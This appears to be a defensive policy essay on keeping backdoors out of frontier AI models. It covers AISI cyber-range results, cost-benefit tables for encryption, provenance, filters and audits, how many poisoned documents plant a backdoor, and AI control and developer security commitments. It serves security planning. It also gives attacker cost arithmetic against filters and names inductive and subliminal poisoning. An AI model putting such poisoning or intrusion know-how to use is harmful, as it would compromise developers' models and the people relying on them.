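The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models carry out cyberattacks. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber task leading models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then significantly outperformed the faster trend.

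On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from tests on its hardest simulated company network so far. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the research part of the network in every completed run, without human help. The network had strong security controls, and its builders had not planted a way in. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. RFJ's *OpenAI pulvérise un test de cybersécurité ultra difficile* (2026), a wire report on a Swiss radio station's website, reports a time of just over five hours for the same model, which may refer to its fastest run. It adds that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network.

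The $168 figure isn't a reliable estimate of what it would cost a state to break into an AI developer, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and no security team was watching the network. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. AISI still regards the results as a lower bound, and expects that larger budgets or human guidance could improve on them.

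Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is more cautious, saying that the model's capabilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The two results aren't necessarily in conflict, since networks can be hardened to very different degrees. Irregular's scores on separate skills are more useful for judging stealth. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 100% of tasks on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 52% on evading detection, compared with 51% for Sol. If that pattern holds, AI is making it easier to break in but not much easier to stay hidden, and a state that wants a secret backdoor needs to do both.

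In the invented example, if the chance that tampering enters training doubled from 10% to 20%, tampering's reliability would rise to 5%, still below poisoning's 6%. Better hacking doesn't let anyone forge an authentication tag. AI can also write poisoned documents, although these were already easy to produce.

An AI system that can take over a network's administrator accounts, as the two models did in AISI's test, would often reach the servers that hold the data, code and weights. Easier intrusion therefore makes those servers more attractive targets. It helps update tampering mainly where an attacker can take over a router but not the machines behind it.

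## Where a developer's security spending does most

A developer should spend its next dollar on whatever removes the most expected harm. Poisoned web pages may be the most likely source of a backdoor, but no known measure stops them reliably. Authenticated encryption between sites almost completely stops a rarer attack, tampering with updates in transit, and may cost little, so a developer with an unencrypted link should probably buy it first. Once the link is encrypted, further spending does more elsewhere.

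### An example with invented costs

A developer can compare measures by working out, for each one,

harm removed per dollar = (chance of a backdoor before − chance after) × harm / cost

Suppose, using invented figures, that a working backdoor in the developer's next model would cause $10 billion of harm. The developer estimates a 3% chance of a backdoor from poisoned web pages, 1% from altered traffic on the unencrypted link between its sites, and 2% from intruders or insiders at the sites.

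| Measure | Cost | Effect | Expected harm removed | Per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated encryption between sites | $5 million | Cuts the link's 1% to 0.05% | $95 million | $19 |
| Model audits | $30 million | Cut every chance by a fifth | $120 million | $4 |
| Provenance records and searches | $20 million | Cut the web's 3% to 2.4% | $60 million | $3 |
| Endpoint and insider controls | $50 million | Cut the sites' 2% to 1% | $100 million | $2 |

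Encrypting the updates sent between training sites comes first because it is cheap and closes off that whole route of attack, even though poisoned pages are three times as likely to succeed as tampered updates. A second layer of encryption, for another $5 million, could remove at most the remaining 0.05% risk. That reduction is worth $5 million, so the second layer would return at most $1 per dollar spent, while model audits would still return about $3.40.

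Encryption would remain the best first purchase until it cost about $24 million, or roughly $600,000 per device with twenty connections and one device at each end. This would still be true if blocked attackers switched to poisoning. If every state that would have succeeded by tampering with updates on the link published poisoned documents instead, and this worked a fifth as often, encryption would still return about $15 per dollar.

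A developer that trains at a single site has no link between sites to protect. Google and Microsoft say they already protect customers' traffic between their data centres, so a developer that rents from them may only need to check where that protection ends.

Which measures are worth paying for also depends on whose harm the developer counts. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo argues that companies bear only a fraction of the harm. For example, a backdoor planted for use in a war doesn't affect the company's profits in peacetime, and a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind competitors that don't. If the developer in the example bore a tenth of the harm, encryption would save it $1.90 per dollar spent and every other measure less than 50 cents, so a company that counted only its own losses would pay only to encrypt the link.

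Few public figures are available to replace the invented ones. Nevo expects full-scale data centres at SL5, RAND's highest security level, to cost tens of billions of dollars, but that money would protect entire facilities against the most capable states. Prices and staffing figures for encrypting a training link, keeping provenance records or auditing a frontier model for backdoors don't seem to be public.

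In May 2026, Anthropic postponed the first phase of a prototype research environment with isolated networks from that month to September, according to its *Previous goals* (2026). It moved the resources to a long list of more ordinary security improvements, which it expected to add more safety. It also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years.

### What each measure covers

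Measures that cover several routes are worth more when a developer doesn't know which one an attacker will take.

| Measure | Poisoned web pages | Traffic altered on the link | Intruder or insider at a site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated encryption between sites | No effect | Stops it | No effect |
| Provenance records and data filters | Raise the attacker's costs and help to trace the source | No effect | Can expose documents added to the stored corpus |
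| Endpoint and insider controls | Keep the filters secret | Protect the encryption keys | Make the attack harder |
| Model audits | May find the backdoor | May find the backdoor | May find the backdoor |

Basic provenance records take up little storage. At 200 bytes per document, records for ten billion documents would fill two terabytes, as much as one update for a model with a trillion weights. Banerjee and Aarne also describe a much fuller record, which would store the weights, gradients, optimiser state and data for every training step. They expect this to create major storage bottlenecks.

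To secure endpoints and guard against insiders, Banerjee and Aarne suggest storing data where nobody can overwrite it, requiring several people to approve any dataset change, and having someone independent check that the released model matches an approved checkpoint. They note that senior executives are harder to control because they can often override security rules.

The same controls help against poisoned web pages by making it harder for an intruder to study the filters. An intruder could also replace a good filter with a worse one. To detect this, Banerjee and Aarne recommend adding known malicious samples to the incoming data and checking that the filters catch them. These tests should be cheap compared with most other measures.

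These controls take up working time. For instance, a developer could divide the work on filters between teams so that no single employee understands the whole system. This limits what an insider can give away, but it slows the work and could make the filters worse.

Endpoint controls look expensive in the invented example partly because it includes only the harm from backdoors. The same controls make the model's weights harder to steal. If they also prevented $150 million of expected harm from theft, each dollar spent on them would prevent $5 of expected harm instead of $2, and they would be the best purchase after encryption.

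Model audits can find backdoors whatever route the attacker used, including routes nobody thought to guard against. However, no current method can certify that a frontier model is free of backdoors. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to run automated audits at every checkpoint. This could also save money, because if an audit finds a backdoor after post-training but the same audit finds nothing in the pretrained model, the developer has some reason to repeat only post-training. If the audit misses many backdoors, though, its finding nothing is weak evidence that the pretrained model is clean.

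### Whether filtering can stop 250 documents

Paying for filters is largely pointless against a simple backdoor, because an attacker needs only 250 documents among trillions of tokens. Suppose 4% of the poisoned documents an attacker publishes would normally enter the corpus, and the developer adds a filter that catches 99% of those. The attacker then has to publish 625,000 documents instead of 6,250. At a guess of one dollar per document, that would cost $625,000. An OC3 operation has a budget of $1 million, and a capable state can spend far more than that.

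The filter would matter much more against an attack that needs 500,000 documents, as the attack in Hu and colleagues' strongest result did. The attacker would then have to publish 1.25 billion documents, which would cost more than the $1 billion budget of an OC5 operation and be very hard to hide. Filtering can therefore be worth paying for even if it never stops a 250-document attack.

However, the 99% figure is hypothetical, and ordinary quality filters barely distinguish poisoned data from clean data. Filtering would also be less effective if frontier models need far fewer than 500,000 documents to learn a harmful action.

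Computing power is unlikely to be the main expense of filtering. Zhao and colleagues' filter took 20 to 50 milliseconds per example in their tests. If it took as long per web document and ran on one GPU at $3 an hour, checking ten billion documents would cost roughly $170,000 to $420,000. The developer would lose more from clean documents that the filter wrongly removed.

Provenance records and later searches can help even when a filter misses poisoned documents. Banerjee and Aarne think the number of catastrophic behaviours may be small, so a developer could search its corpus for each of them, even before an audit reveals a trigger. If a search finds one poisoned document, the developer can use provenance records to look for others from the same source.

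These steps often come after the model's release, so they limit the harm instead of preventing it. In Banerjee and Aarne's fictional case, a backdoored coding agent is in use for nine months before anyone discovers the problem. If the harm grew at a steady rate, discovering the problem after three months would avoid two-thirds of the harm.

Some poison could escape both filters and searches. In an inductive backdoor, the model learns the trigger and the response by generalising from training data that need not contain either. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from apparently unrelated text written by another model with that trait. Banerjee and Aarne know of no way to detect either kind of poison in training data. Subliminal learning works only between models derived from the same base model, so developers should be most careful with text generated by their own models. Recording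 which model wrote each example helps.

A developer or customer can still limit what a model can do in use if nobody finds its backdoor. This approach, called AI control, includes monitoring the model's actions, giving it narrow tasks and running it in an isolated environment. An agent that can connect only to approved addresses can't download an attacker's program from anywhere else, however the attacker planted the backdoor. But this restriction wouldn't stop a model from writing subtly insecure code. Banerjee and Aarne call AI control the least developed of the defences they consider.

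### Official guidance on data and facilities

*AI Data Security* (May 2025) gives the most direct official advice on poisoning. The NSA wrote this information sheet with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI, and security agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is mainly for organisations that use AI systems, including defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure, but much of it also applies to developers.

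The sheet recommends a signed provenance database where people can add entries but can't change existing ones unnoticed. Developers should sign each dataset when they collect it, and anyone who later revises it should sign the new version. If the database fails its certificate check at the start of a training run, the developer should abort the run and audit the data. Like hashes, signatures would expose later changes to the corpus but not poison that was already in the original crawl.

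For web data, the agencies concede that they can't prescribe a precise way to filter out poison, and they call filtering "a best-effort endeavor". They suggest trusting an item, such as an image and its caption, only when it appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to control many of them. For text, this rule would exclude much of what a frontier model learns, because that material appears in only a few places. The agencies also advise organisations that can't check web-crawled data properly not to use it until better ways to establish trust exist.

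Two pieces of the sheet's advice fit backdoors poorly. One is to add clean data so that the model forgets the poison. Five months after the sheet came out, Souly and colleagues reported that extra clean data did little to stop a backdoor during pretraining. The agencies also say that sudden, dramatic changes in a model's performance are more likely to indicate an attack than gradual ones. That may help catch sabotage, but a good backdoor leaves ordinary performance almost unchanged.

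The sheet recommends encrypting data in transit, which would help protect the link between training sites. It also recommends secure multiparty computation for training on several separate datasets, which it discusses as a way to protect privacy. Jagielski and colleagues found that some forms of secure multiparty computation still let a dishonest participant alter the training.

RAND designed its security levels to address weight theft. In August 2026, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposed an SL5 design for facilities that run finished models. The design would divide each facility into strictly separate parts, with hardware that lets data pass in only one direction. Engineers would use mathematical proofs to check the most important components. RAND says proven technology is enough to build such a facility today.

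The design protects trained models but not the training process, so a backdoor planted earlier would enter the facility as part of the weights. Limited connectivity might still stop a backdoor that has to contact an outside address. Together with fixed software and restricted physical access, it makes the facilities unsuitable for most commercial services. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

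Pretraining on open-web data would be harder to do in such a facility, because the developer has to bring in trillions of tokens that strangers wrote. Nevo also proposes starting with small pilot facilities that run models but don't pretrain them.

### What developers have promised

Developers' public safety frameworks are mostly voluntary. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, companies generally promise to test their models for severe risks and to reduce those risks through information security, safeguards on use and accountability measures.

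A promise to prevent weight theft may do little against backdoors. A limit on outgoing data, for example, doesn't stop poisoned documents from coming in. Nevo criticised the frameworks that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had in 2025 for setting security requirements too low. That criticism was about the companies' general level of protection and doesn't show what either now promises about backdoors.

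In its roadmap, updated on 19 October, Anthropic (2026) aims to harden its internal systems by July 2027 against attempts to compromise its model weights and training. By January 2027, it wants central records of all its critical AI development work, which AI systems would search for signs of trouble. One stated purpose is to make sure that insiders, attackers or AI models haven't manipulated the training. These records could help expose an altered training script or an unusual change to a dataset, but they would be less useful against a poisoned web page that entered the corpus through the normal process.

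These are public goals that Anthropic says it does not treat as hard commitments. Its broader framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), goes further in its recommendations for the whole industry. The policy says that once AI can automate AI research, developers should argue convincingly that nobody has deliberately trained dangerous goals into their models. It also recommends protection against malicious insiders with the highest level of access, including the chief executive. But Anthropic says it can't commit to meeting these recommendations on its own.

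Anthropic's existing ASL-3 security standard is weaker against insiders. In May 2025, the company excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state from the standard's scope, according to its record of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). Before that, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The gap is significant because recruiting an insider is one of the best ways for a state to plant a secret loyalty in a model. The planned monitoring of internal development could narrow the gap.

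Anthropic has also built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. This would help detect whether someone had swapped or changed the model after training, but the check would still pass if the backdoor were already in the approved weights.

Another measure was more relevant to poisoned data. Anthropic reviewed a sample of its post-training data and rewards for conflicts with Claude's Constitution, the document that describes how it wants its Claude models to behave. It later stopped running the review routinely because it found nothing that its existing checks weren't already catching. That may have been sensible, but a review can find nothing either because the data is clean or because the reviewer misses the poison. Planting known malicious samples for the reviewer to find would help to tell which.

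The main text of the July 2026 policy doesn't mention poisoned web data or traffic between training sites. It discusses integrity mainly in terms of unauthorised changes to models, insiders, and models trained with dangerous goals. Anthropic redacts its public roadmap, partly to avoid helping attackers, so it may have protections that it doesn't describe. These documents don't show whether it encrypts the links between its training sites or how it looks for poisoned pretraining data.
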